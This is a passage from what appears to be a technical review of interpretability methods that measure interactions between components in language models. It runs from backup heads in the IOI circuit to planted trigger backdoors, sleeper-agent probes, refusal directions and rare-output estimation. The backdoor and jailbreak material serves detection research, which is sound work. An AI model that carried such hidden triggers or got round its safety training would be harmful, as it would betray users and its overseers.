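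To test whether the backups' response protects the answer, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it did when the backups could respond. Normalisation explains little of the response, since the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance when the team held the normalisation factors at their original values.

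Ablating both groups shows the interaction most clearly:

| Ablated heads | Sum of single costs | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint effect is almost twice the sum. Treating each group as a single unit gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Removing a random set of the same size had a roughly additive effect, so the removal of 11 heads does not by itself explain the interaction.

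The heads labeled "backup" do not all behave the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed heads by substituting values from contrasting prompts instead of zeros. Removing L10H2 hurt the model by 0.05 with the name movers in place and by 0.31 once they were gone. L11H2 went from hurting the model by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But L10H10, one of the backups most similar to a name mover, had about the same effect with or without the name movers, although its clearly negative single-component interaction INT might have suggested that it stands in for them.

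### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that ordinary scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from a head that does nothing. Their proof uses a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are ablated, and let the output be

z = base + [q + (1 − q)b]·w,

where b is the activity of the backup and w is the change in the logits that produces the right answer. A second head, n, does not appear in the formula at all. Both heads have an activity of 1, and ablation sets it to 0.

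With the primaries present, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b or n doesn't change the output, and the derivative of the output with respect to either is zero. Any score calculated from a head's activity, its derivative and its single-ablation effect is therefore the same for both. When the primaries are ablated, the bracket equals b, and ablating the backup removes the answer.

The proof does not cover every measurement on an intact model. In the same example, the mixed second derivative with respect to q and b is −w, which would reveal the backup. Real backups also leave other traces, such as being active on the same inputs as the primaries.

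### Conditional co-ablation

The method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, needs a set of primary heads to start from. It then works as follows:

1. Ablate each candidate head alone and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate all the primary heads together and record the new output.
3. With the primaries still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and measure the further change.
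4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit shifts, with each token weighted by its original probability. Adding the same number to every logit therefore counts as no change, and computing the size does not require the right answer.

The change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all interaction terms that contain the candidate and at least one primary. With three primaries, there are seven such terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The method measures only their sum, so terms with opposite signs can cancel and hide an interaction.

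On the IOI circuit, the ranking had a recovery score of 0.941. This is the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking by single ablations scored 0.603, and the best standard attribution method on the intact model scored 0.665. Ranking by effects measured only after removing the primaries scored 0.758, so comparing those effects with the ones in the intact model improves the ranking.

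A score of 0.941 still leaves many false positives, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are documented backups. The top eight heads included four of them, and the top 20 included about six. Some of the other heads may be undocumented backups. When the team held the top eight at their original outputs after ablating the primaries, the logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

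The result depends on choosing the right primaries. One test compared 5,000 random sets of three heads with the name movers by how much removing each set changed the output. When the 16 closest matches were used as primaries, the recovery score averaged only 0.40. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered its score to 0.74.

Simpler measurements did almost as well on this circuit. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers in the intact model scored 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name scored 0.96. The second measurement requires knowing what name movers do, and an investigator studying a new circuit may not know what its heads do.

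No other model has a comparable list of documented backups, so checks on other models are less direct. In eight models from six other families, Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads as primaries and ablated ten more heads chosen by their method. This did more damage than ablating ten random heads in all eight models. But choosing the ten heads by single ablations did even more damage in three of the models, and one gradient-based method had a slightly higher average across model families. The method finds important heads in other models, but these results don't show that it finds backups better than simpler methods.

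### Learned sets

If the primary heads are unknown, one option is to learn which sets of components matter. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. Her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle.

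In a model, the equivalent is to ablate some heads while pinning later heads, called witnesses, at their original outputs so that they cannot compensate. In the IOI circuit without witnesses, removing the name movers lowered performance by 0.14, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.74. With witnesses, the drops were 1.16 and 0.60, so removing the name movers had the larger effect. That larger effect was measured with compensation blocked, so it does not predict the effect of removing the name movers from the unmodified model.

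Their search method, JuntaLearner, gives each head an adjustable number that sets how likely it is to be chosen:

1. Draw several sets of heads according to these numbers.
2. Patch each set to its values on a contrasting prompt, with none, some or all of the eligible later heads pinned.
3. Use gradients to favour the heads whose presence in a set increases the damage.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets, and rank the heads by the gradients recorded along the way.

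The number of runs does not grow with the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head separately took 97 minutes. On two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than patching the heads separately.

JuntaLearner's rankings were only slightly better than those from single-head patching. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested both on 15 combinations of model and task and averaged scores over circuits of different sizes. With one fixed configuration per model, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 on how much damage removing the circuit does, compared with 0.64 for single-head patching. Both scored 0.59 on how well the circuit works alone. Choosing the best configuration for each task raised JuntaLearner's scores to 0.67 and 0.61, but these are biased upward because the configurations were chosen using the same scores.

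Training JuntaLearner on sets of heads rather than single heads improved all the scores. Pinning all eligible heads lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but lowered the other scores.

### Designed group measurements

Another approach is to ablate many overlapping groups of components and work out the individual effects from the results. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) writes this as y = Ax + w. Each row of A records which components one experiment changes, x contains the unknown effects, y contains the measurements, and w is whatever Ax leaves out. If an experiment changes only heads 2 and 5, its measurement is the sum of their effects, plus w. To include their interaction, the equation needs another column in A, containing the product of the entries for the two heads.

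Estimating the effects of single components and pairs usually takes at least as many measurements as there are unknown effects, but far fewer can be enough if almost all the effects are zero. Erramilli tested this on an artificial function of 64 components with 2,080 single and pair terms, only four of them nonzero. An algorithm that adds one term at a time recovered the interacting pairs and predicted new interventions accurately using 64 to 72 group measurements, depending on the size of the intervention. Testing every pair would have taken 2,016 measurements.

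The saving depends on the interactions being few. It also depends on the groups, because two components that always change together are indistinguishable. The strategies therefore have different blind spots:

| Strategy | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| every pair of GPT-2's heads | 10,296 joint ablations | effects that need three or more heads |
| conditional co-ablation | 283 ablations for 141 candidates | backups for heads outside the chosen primary set |
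| JuntaLearner | fixed by the training budget, whatever the number of heads | which heads interact, since it returns only a ranking |
| group measurements | 64 to 72 in the artificial test | interactions that are numerous or of an order the equations leave out |

(Each ablation in the table means a pass over the whole set of prompts.)

### When one number per pair is not enough

Many methods summarise the relation between two components with a single signed number. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a number mixes up what a component contributes in any context, what other components can replace, and what it contributes only in combination with them.

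The proof uses three random bits and a function that returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two of the bits does not help predict the answer, but knowing all three reduces the expected squared error from one half to zero. The entire effect is therefore a three-way term of one half. Some methods of scoring pairs give every pair a zero, which hides the effect. Others spread the effect over the pairs and give each a score of magnitude one quarter, which suggests pairwise interactions that do not exist.

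Aghilar and colleagues instead measure how much a component improves the prediction in every context, where a context is a set of other components already present. They report three numbers:

- The unique part is the smallest gain in any context.
- The redundant part is the gain when the component is alone, minus the smallest gain.
- The synergistic part is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when it is alone.

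In the example, each bit has a unique part of 0, a redundant part of 0 and a synergistic part of one half.

They also ran all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads and recorded, for each pair of heads, the strongest cooperation and the strongest redundancy in any context. For pairs of name movers, the strongest cooperation averaged 0.272 and the strongest redundancy averaged 0.165. The same two heads can therefore cooperate in one context and replace each other in another, and averaging over contexts would partly cancel the two effects.

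The theorem covers this three-bit function, and Aghilar and colleagues say it is not a universal impossibility result. The full inclusion–exclusion sum keeps the three-way term and reproduces every joint effect, so the theorem is an objection to stopping at pairs, not to the full sum. The three-part summary also loses information, because it gives the extremes without the contexts that produce them. Finding those extremes requires testing every combination.

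### When pairwise terms are enough

Pairwise terms are enough when the three-way and higher terms are small for the ablations that the explanation has to predict. For three components, the pairwise prediction is

D(A,B,C) ≈ D(A,B) + D(A,C) + D(B,C) − D(A) − D(B) − D(C),

and its error is exactly the three-way term.

Pairwise predictions of ablation effects fail in two simple cases. If any one of three components is enough, removing one or two of them has no effect, so the pairwise prediction for removing all three is 0, although the true effect is 1. In a chain of five components that are all necessary, every ablation has an effect of 1. The sum of the five single effects gives a prediction of 5 for removing the whole chain. Including the ten pair terms, each −1, changes the prediction to −5, which is further from the true effect of 1.

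A test on joint ablations that played no part in the fitting can detect such failures:

1. Decide which joint ablations the explanation has to predict, including how many components they remove.
2. Measure a sample of them and set some aside.
3. Fit single effects to the rest and predict the ones set aside.
4. Add pair terms, and keep them only if they reduce the error on the set-aside ablations by more than measurement noise.
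5. If large errors remain, add higher-order terms or divide the model into different components.

Erramilli ran a test of this kind on the IOI name movers, backups and negative name movers, using 239 different ablations of these 13 heads. The table shows how much of the variance each model predicted in ablations left out of the fitting:

| Terms in the model | Variance predicted |
|---|---|
| separate effects of the three groups | 75.2% |
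| plus name movers × backups | 77.4% |
| plus name movers × negative name movers | 88.7% |
| plus all three pairs of groups | 90.7% |

Including the backup interaction improved the average prediction by only two percentage points, but leaving it out can cause a large error. On one prompt template, removing the name movers reduced performance by 0.463 and removing the backups reduced it by 0.350, while removing both reduced it by 1.869. Adding the two separate effects predicts a drop of 0.813, less than half the actual drop. Few of the 239 ablations came close to removing both groups completely, so the average hardly reflects this error. The set-aside ablations should therefore include the extreme cases that matter, with their errors reported separately.

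Pairs of groups did not explain everything either. When Erramilli zeroed whole groups, the three-way term was 0.60, larger than the 0.52 for the backups and negative name movers. Pairs were nearly enough for ranking backups, however. When Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with only the pair terms, the recovery score fell from 0.941 to 0.927. This took 567 runs instead of 283 because it tested every candidate with each primary separately.

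Sometimes the effects of individual components are enough to predict their combined effect. Erramilli pushed the internal activity of Qwen-2.5-7B along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and measured the change in how strongly the model favoured refusing a request. On new prompts and a new push size, the directions' individual effects predicted 98.3% of the variance, and adding interactions between all 28 pairs brought no detectable improvement. But the reported errors imply that these changes had a standard deviation of only about 0.04 on a log-probability scale. Interactions shrink faster than individual effects as an intervention gets smaller, so they could still matter for stronger pushes.

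## Safety-relevant behaviour that low-order terms can miss

In Erramilli's experiment on Qwen, adding up individual effects predicted small changes in refusal almost perfectly. Safety work also has to deal with behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, such as writing harmful code when the prompt contains a certain phrase. It is easy to prove that a low-order explanation can miss such behaviour, but the evidence on whether this happens in trained language models is mixed.

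### A behaviour that needs eight conditions at once

Suppose a model misbehaves only when k independent yes-or-no conditions all hold, and each holds half the time. Let sᵢ be 1 if condition i holds and −1 if it does not. The output is 1 when the model misbehaves and 0 otherwise:

f = (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂) … (1 + sₖ)/2ᵏ.

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each subset of the conditions, each with coefficient 1/2ᵏ. The 2ᵏ − 1 non-constant terms are uncorrelated and contribute equally to the variance. Of these, k involve a single condition, so the best fit of degree one explains k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance, which is 67% for k = 2, 27% for k = 4 and 3% for k = 8.

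When all the conditions hold, every term is positive. With k = 8, the prediction for that case is therefore the number of terms kept, including the constant, divided by 256:

| Highest degree kept | Variance explained | Prediction when all eight hold (true value 1) | Mean squared error over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.004 | 0.0039 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.035 | 0.0038 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.145 | 0.0033 |
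| 4 | 64% | 0.64 | 0.0014 |
| 6 | 96% | 0.96 | 0.0001 |

Average scores barely fall when an explanation misses this behaviour. The behaviour occurs on one input in 256, so an explanation that predicts it never happens is right 99.6% of the time. The behaviour's variance is only 0.0039, so if the rest of the output has a variance of 1, an explanation of everything else still accounts for 99.6% of the total variance.

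These figures depend on how often each condition holds, as the earlier fits to inputs and outputs did. If each of the eight conditions held 90% of the time, the best degree-one fit would explain 67% of the variance and predict 0.81 when all eight hold. If each held 10% of the time, it would explain less than a millionth of the variance.

A behaviour of high degree can come from a short path, as in the earlier four-input example. One ReLU unit can count how many of eight conditions hold and subtract 7, so that it outputs 1 when all eight hold and 0 otherwise. Later layers then need only that unit's output, so a behaviour of degree eight in the inputs can be of degree one in the residual stream halfway through the model.

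### Triggers planted in language models

Researchers study rare behaviour by training models to have it. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, examined an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during training. The trigger, a three-word, nine-token Latin phrase, makes the model continue English text in French. The researchers scored the model's output by taking the average logit of typical French tokens minus that of typical English ones.

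The trigger resembles the conjunction above but is less strict. The model favoured French on 98% of prompts with the phrase intact, and on 12% with its nine tokens in random order. Rearranging whole words had less effect. The model still switched at least 96% of the time for five of the six possible word orders, and 70% of the time for the sixth, the full reversal.

To find the components responsible, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with noise and restored one component at a time to its value from the intact prompt. The last layer's MLP restored 62% of the effect, and the attention block in layer 17 restored 22%. None of the heads that first combine the trigger's tokens restored more than about 3%, and the ten strongest of them together accounted for 20% to 25%.

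A rule that keeps only components with an effect of at least 5% would find the MLP that produces the French output but drop all of those early heads. The explanation would then have no link from the trigger to the switch. The signal is hard to capture because it comes from many weak terms, even though the routes may be short.

Kulumba and colleagues add 62% and 22% and attribute the remaining 16% to distributed contributions and interactions. The 16% does not reliably measure the interactions, because the sum omits the MLPs in layers 5 to 30. Restoring any one of these MLPs made the model favour English more, by 5% to 20% of the trigger's effect. Together the 26 MLPs contribute −130% or less, so including them would make the total negative. The researchers explain the negative values as an artefact of restoring one component while everything around it runs on the corrupted prompt, but such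 an artefact is itself an interaction.

A coarser intervention, replacing the whole residual stream at the last token, removed about 95% of the effect at any of the three layers tested. The replacement came from a prompt with common English words in place of the trigger. Nearly all of the signal therefore passes through that one position, even though the early heads jointly write it there.

Looking for French inside the model would not have revealed the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, which classify text from a weighted sum of the stream's entries, to tell French from English. Between layers 17 and 26, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, although interventions showed the signal was present.

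The components can also look ordinary. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the heads such triggers activate overlap substantially with the heads that normally represent the output language. An explanation built from ordinary text could correctly label these as language heads without showing that triggers also activate them.

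Other planted behaviour has been easy to detect. Barez and colleagues describe probes for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. The probes were fitted to examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet they ranked a random triggered input above a random normal one more than 99% of the time. In these models, behaviour that depended on a specific trigger left a nearly linear signal in the stream. Barez and colleagues note that this helps with detection but does not support causal claims.

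The results may differ partly because the language probes were meant to detect French, while the sleeper-agent probes used contrasts such as answering yes or no to a question about doing something dangerous. How the developers planted the behaviour may matter too, since *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of such test models depends strongly on how they were trained. Neither result is therefore a good guide to behaviour that nobody planted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that existing detection methods generally assume a certain form of trigger or require labelled examples of the behaviour.

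### Hidden rules with one to four conditions

In a larger experiment, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, such as the level of oversight or whether logging was on, and each rule depended on one to four of them. A stronger language model then tried to infer the rule from ten example answers, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. *Pando* scored each inferred rule by how often it predicted the model's answers to new inputs.

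The table gives the results for models that had not learned to explain their answers:

| Fields in the rule | Examples only | With relevance patching | With attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 57.2% |

Relevance patching, a gradient-based method that scores how much each field affects the answer, did best. Attribution graphs, the path-sum method described earlier, did not reliably improve on the examples alone, possibly because the graphs used transcoders published before this experiment. Whatever the extra training added to the model may therefore have ended up in the error nodes.

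The decline from one field to four is weaker evidence about missing terms than it seems, because a rule with four fields divides the inputs into 16 cases, which ten examples cannot cover. A program given the general form of the rules, which searched for ones that fitted the examples, also fell to 58.2%.

First-order scores still helped to identify the relevant fields. For four-field rules, the overlap between the fields named and the correct ones, which penalises both missed and wrong fields, was 57% with relevance patching and 34% without it. A low-order method can therefore show which conditions matter without showing how they combine. But all these rules gave each answer at least 40% of the time, so the experiment does not cover rare behaviour.

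### Toxic word pairs before and after safety training

Chen and colleagues applied a heavily truncated expansion directly to a safety question. They took the jet bigrams described earlier and added up the probability of those built from a list of toxic keywords, in Llama-2-7B and in its safety-trained chat version. They compared this with ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, and with how often the models produced toxic text after increasingly explicit prompts:

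| Measure | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen score | 21.25 | 0 |
| probability mass of toxic bigrams | 0.03445 | 0.03377 |
| toxic text, no explicit context added | 38% | 23% |
| toxic text, very mild context | 49% | 35% |
| toxic text, medium context | 64% | 64% |
| toxic text, hard context | 88% | 84% |

The benchmark score fell to zero, but the bigram mass fell by only 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training hid the model's toxic knowledge without removing it. The gap between the two models nearly disappears with explicit prompts, which supports this conclusion.

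The learned restraint may instead lie in terms that the bigrams omit. Whether a reply should avoid a word depends on the conversation, but the bigrams leave out all attention and so depend on only one token. They could not show context-dependent restraint, however thorough the training was. Part of the toxic mass may also reflect spelling, because the first half of an offensive word makes the second half likely in any model that has learned the word.

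The two readings are compatible, because the bigram paths could retain toxic associations while paths through attention suppress them. In that case, the bigram mass measures what the model has learned rather than how it will behave, so a nearly constant mass is not evidence that safety training failed.

Several experiments could separate the readings:

- Measure how much the mass of harmless bigrams changed. A 2% fall in toxic bigrams means little if all bigrams changed by about as much.
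- Remove the toxic bigram contributions from the chat model and give it explicit prompts again. If hidden knowledge in these paths produces the toxic text, there should be less of it.
- Copy the chat model's attention weights into the original model. If the restraint lies in attention, the original model's toxicity should fall.

Evidence from another model family suggests that safety training acts in the attention blocks. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-trained version and found that every weight change above their detection threshold was in those blocks. Smaller changes in the MLPs could still matter, and Llama-2 may differ from Qwen.

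### Whether individual effects add up in aligned models

*Perturbation Probing* also contains some of the best evidence that simple sums can work for safety behaviour. It scores each MLP neuron (one entry of an MLP's wide internal vector) by multiplying two numbers. The first is how strongly the neuron's output favours the opening words of a refusal over those of a compliant answer. The second is how much the neuron's activity changes when the prompt changes. Adding these products assumes that neurons act independently.

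The additivity assumption held well for the strongest neurons in Qwen3-4B. Among pairs with measurable individual effects, the joint effect differed from the sum of their individual effects by about 2% on average. For a set of 50 neurons, the additive prediction was within 3.7% of the measured effect.

The researchers also tested whether pairwise interactions could explain the prediction errors. For each prompt, they added up the interactions of 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B and 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B. The totals correlated at only 0.18 and 0.20 with how far the single-neuron prediction fell short. Liu and colleagues call the interactions noisy rather than coherent, and treat the additive ranking as a usable first predictor. With only 16 prompts, however, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.33 to 0.63, so the test cannot rule out a fairly strong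 relation.

Other results in the same paper show interactions that do not look like noise:

- In Llama-3.2-3B, the joint effect was 11% larger than the additive prediction for 50 neurons, 22% larger for 200 and 37% larger for 1,000. Random interactions would tend to cancel as the set grows, but here the excess increased.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, pairs in different layers departed from additivity by 26% on average, compared with 6% for pairs in the same layer. Neurons in the same MLP cannot change each other's activity, while an earlier neuron can change the input of a later one.
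- In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, removing one neuron stopped the model from correcting a false claim on one of 16 prompts, and removing another did so on two. Removing both did so on five.

Additive scores are therefore reasonable for choosing components to test further, but their accuracy varies between models and falls in Llama as the set of components grows. The refusal score also covers only the start of the reply. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons they found control how Qwen phrases a refusal more than whether it refuses.

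### Refusal along one direction or many

A path sum of refusal would be much simpler if the behaviour depended on a single direction in the residual stream. *Minionese* (2026) reviews the debate over whether it does. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing one direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusal of harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions with these effects. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) has stopped it from refusing.

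*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Cosine similarities between pairs of directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Two directions have a cosine of 0.5 if they share a part that makes up half of each one's squared length and the rest is unrelated, so these figures fit a shared core with substantial differences. Steering along the different directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Ablation showed that several components remained.

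Whether refusal counts as one direction or many depends on the test. One direction may be enough to change the behaviour even if other components can also produce it. Those components matter for an explanation meant to show that a model will refuse, because they may respond to requests that the main direction does not respond to.

Counting directions also does not show whether their effects are additive, because two directions can be at right angles and still interact when both reach the same MLP. Wollschläger and colleagues argue that identifying separate mechanisms requires looking at nonlinear as well as linear effects.

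### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probability of outputs that random testing would almost never produce. They studied small transformers that always choose the highest-scoring token, and compared searching for inputs that cause a given output with extrapolating from the model's usual activations. Both did better than plain sampling, and searching did best.

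*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on models with one, two and four layers. The outputs had probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. Searching for inputs that produce the rarest outputs often found none, which gave an estimate of zero. An earlier evaluation had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would not be known in practice.

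An estimate that ignores dependence can exaggerate a danger instead of hiding it, as happened with the extrapolation method. The method splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder, so a thousand recordings give a million artificial activations. This works if the two parts are independent, but making them uncorrelated does not guarantee independence. The estimates were generally too high, most of all for the rarest outputs.

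Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that moves towards the rare output in stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six stages with a probability of one tenth each give one in a million. Its estimates were less biased than the older method's, but they varied more between target tokens, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations was wrong. The older method scored better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty than overestimates, as they might in an audit for catastrophic failures.

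Truncated expansions can also work well for rare events. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) presents a method that calculates the distribution of activations layer by layer without running any inputs. The method tracks means, covariances and some higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. With terms up to order three, it estimated probabilities of about two in a million with an error below 30%. Random sampling with similar computation used about 5,700 samples, so it would usually have estimated the probability as zero.

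That success depended on knowing which terms were safe to drop. In a wide random network, covariances between different neurons are small, but terms in which the same neuron appears more than once are not. When Wu and colleagues removed their special treatment of repeated neurons, the error stopped shrinking as the network became wider. Their guarantees cover only networks with random weights, and the researchers leave trained networks to future work. Training can create coordinated structure that makes the omitted terms large.

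### Checks for omitted terms

An explanation needs testing on inputs where the behaviour occurs. In the eight-condition example, changing one condition on a random input affects the output only if the other seven hold, which happens on one in 128 inputs. On an input that meets all eight, switching off any one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so eight single changes are enough to find every condition.

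Inputs that trigger the behaviour can be hard to find. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that standard evaluation sets may not include the trigger. Random search is impractical for long triggers, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁴² sequences of nine tokens. Known incidents and prompts written to provoke the behaviour are better starting points. If nobody can produce an example, a good fit on ordinary text does not show that the behaviour is absent.

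Researchers should also ablate the omitted components together, on the same inputs. The early heads in the language-switching model each look negligible alone, as dormant backups do, so small individual scores don't rule out a large joint effect. Removing the omitted components in increasingly large groups can show whether the error grows faster than the sum of the individual effects, as it did in Llama-3.2-3B.

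Reports of an explanation's accuracy should give the worst error as well as the average. In the eight-condition example, the error when all conditions hold is exactly 256 times the mean squared error, whatever the degree of the fit. A fit with a mean squared error of only 0.0033 therefore predicts 0.145 where the true value is 1.

The largest error found in testing is only a lower bound on the largest possible error, so the report should also state which inputs were tested, how many there were, and whether anyone tried to make the explanation fail. If n independent random tests reveal no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 10,000 tests, that is 0.03%, or up to about 300 failures in a million uses. This bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and someone who knows what triggers a failure can produce it every time.
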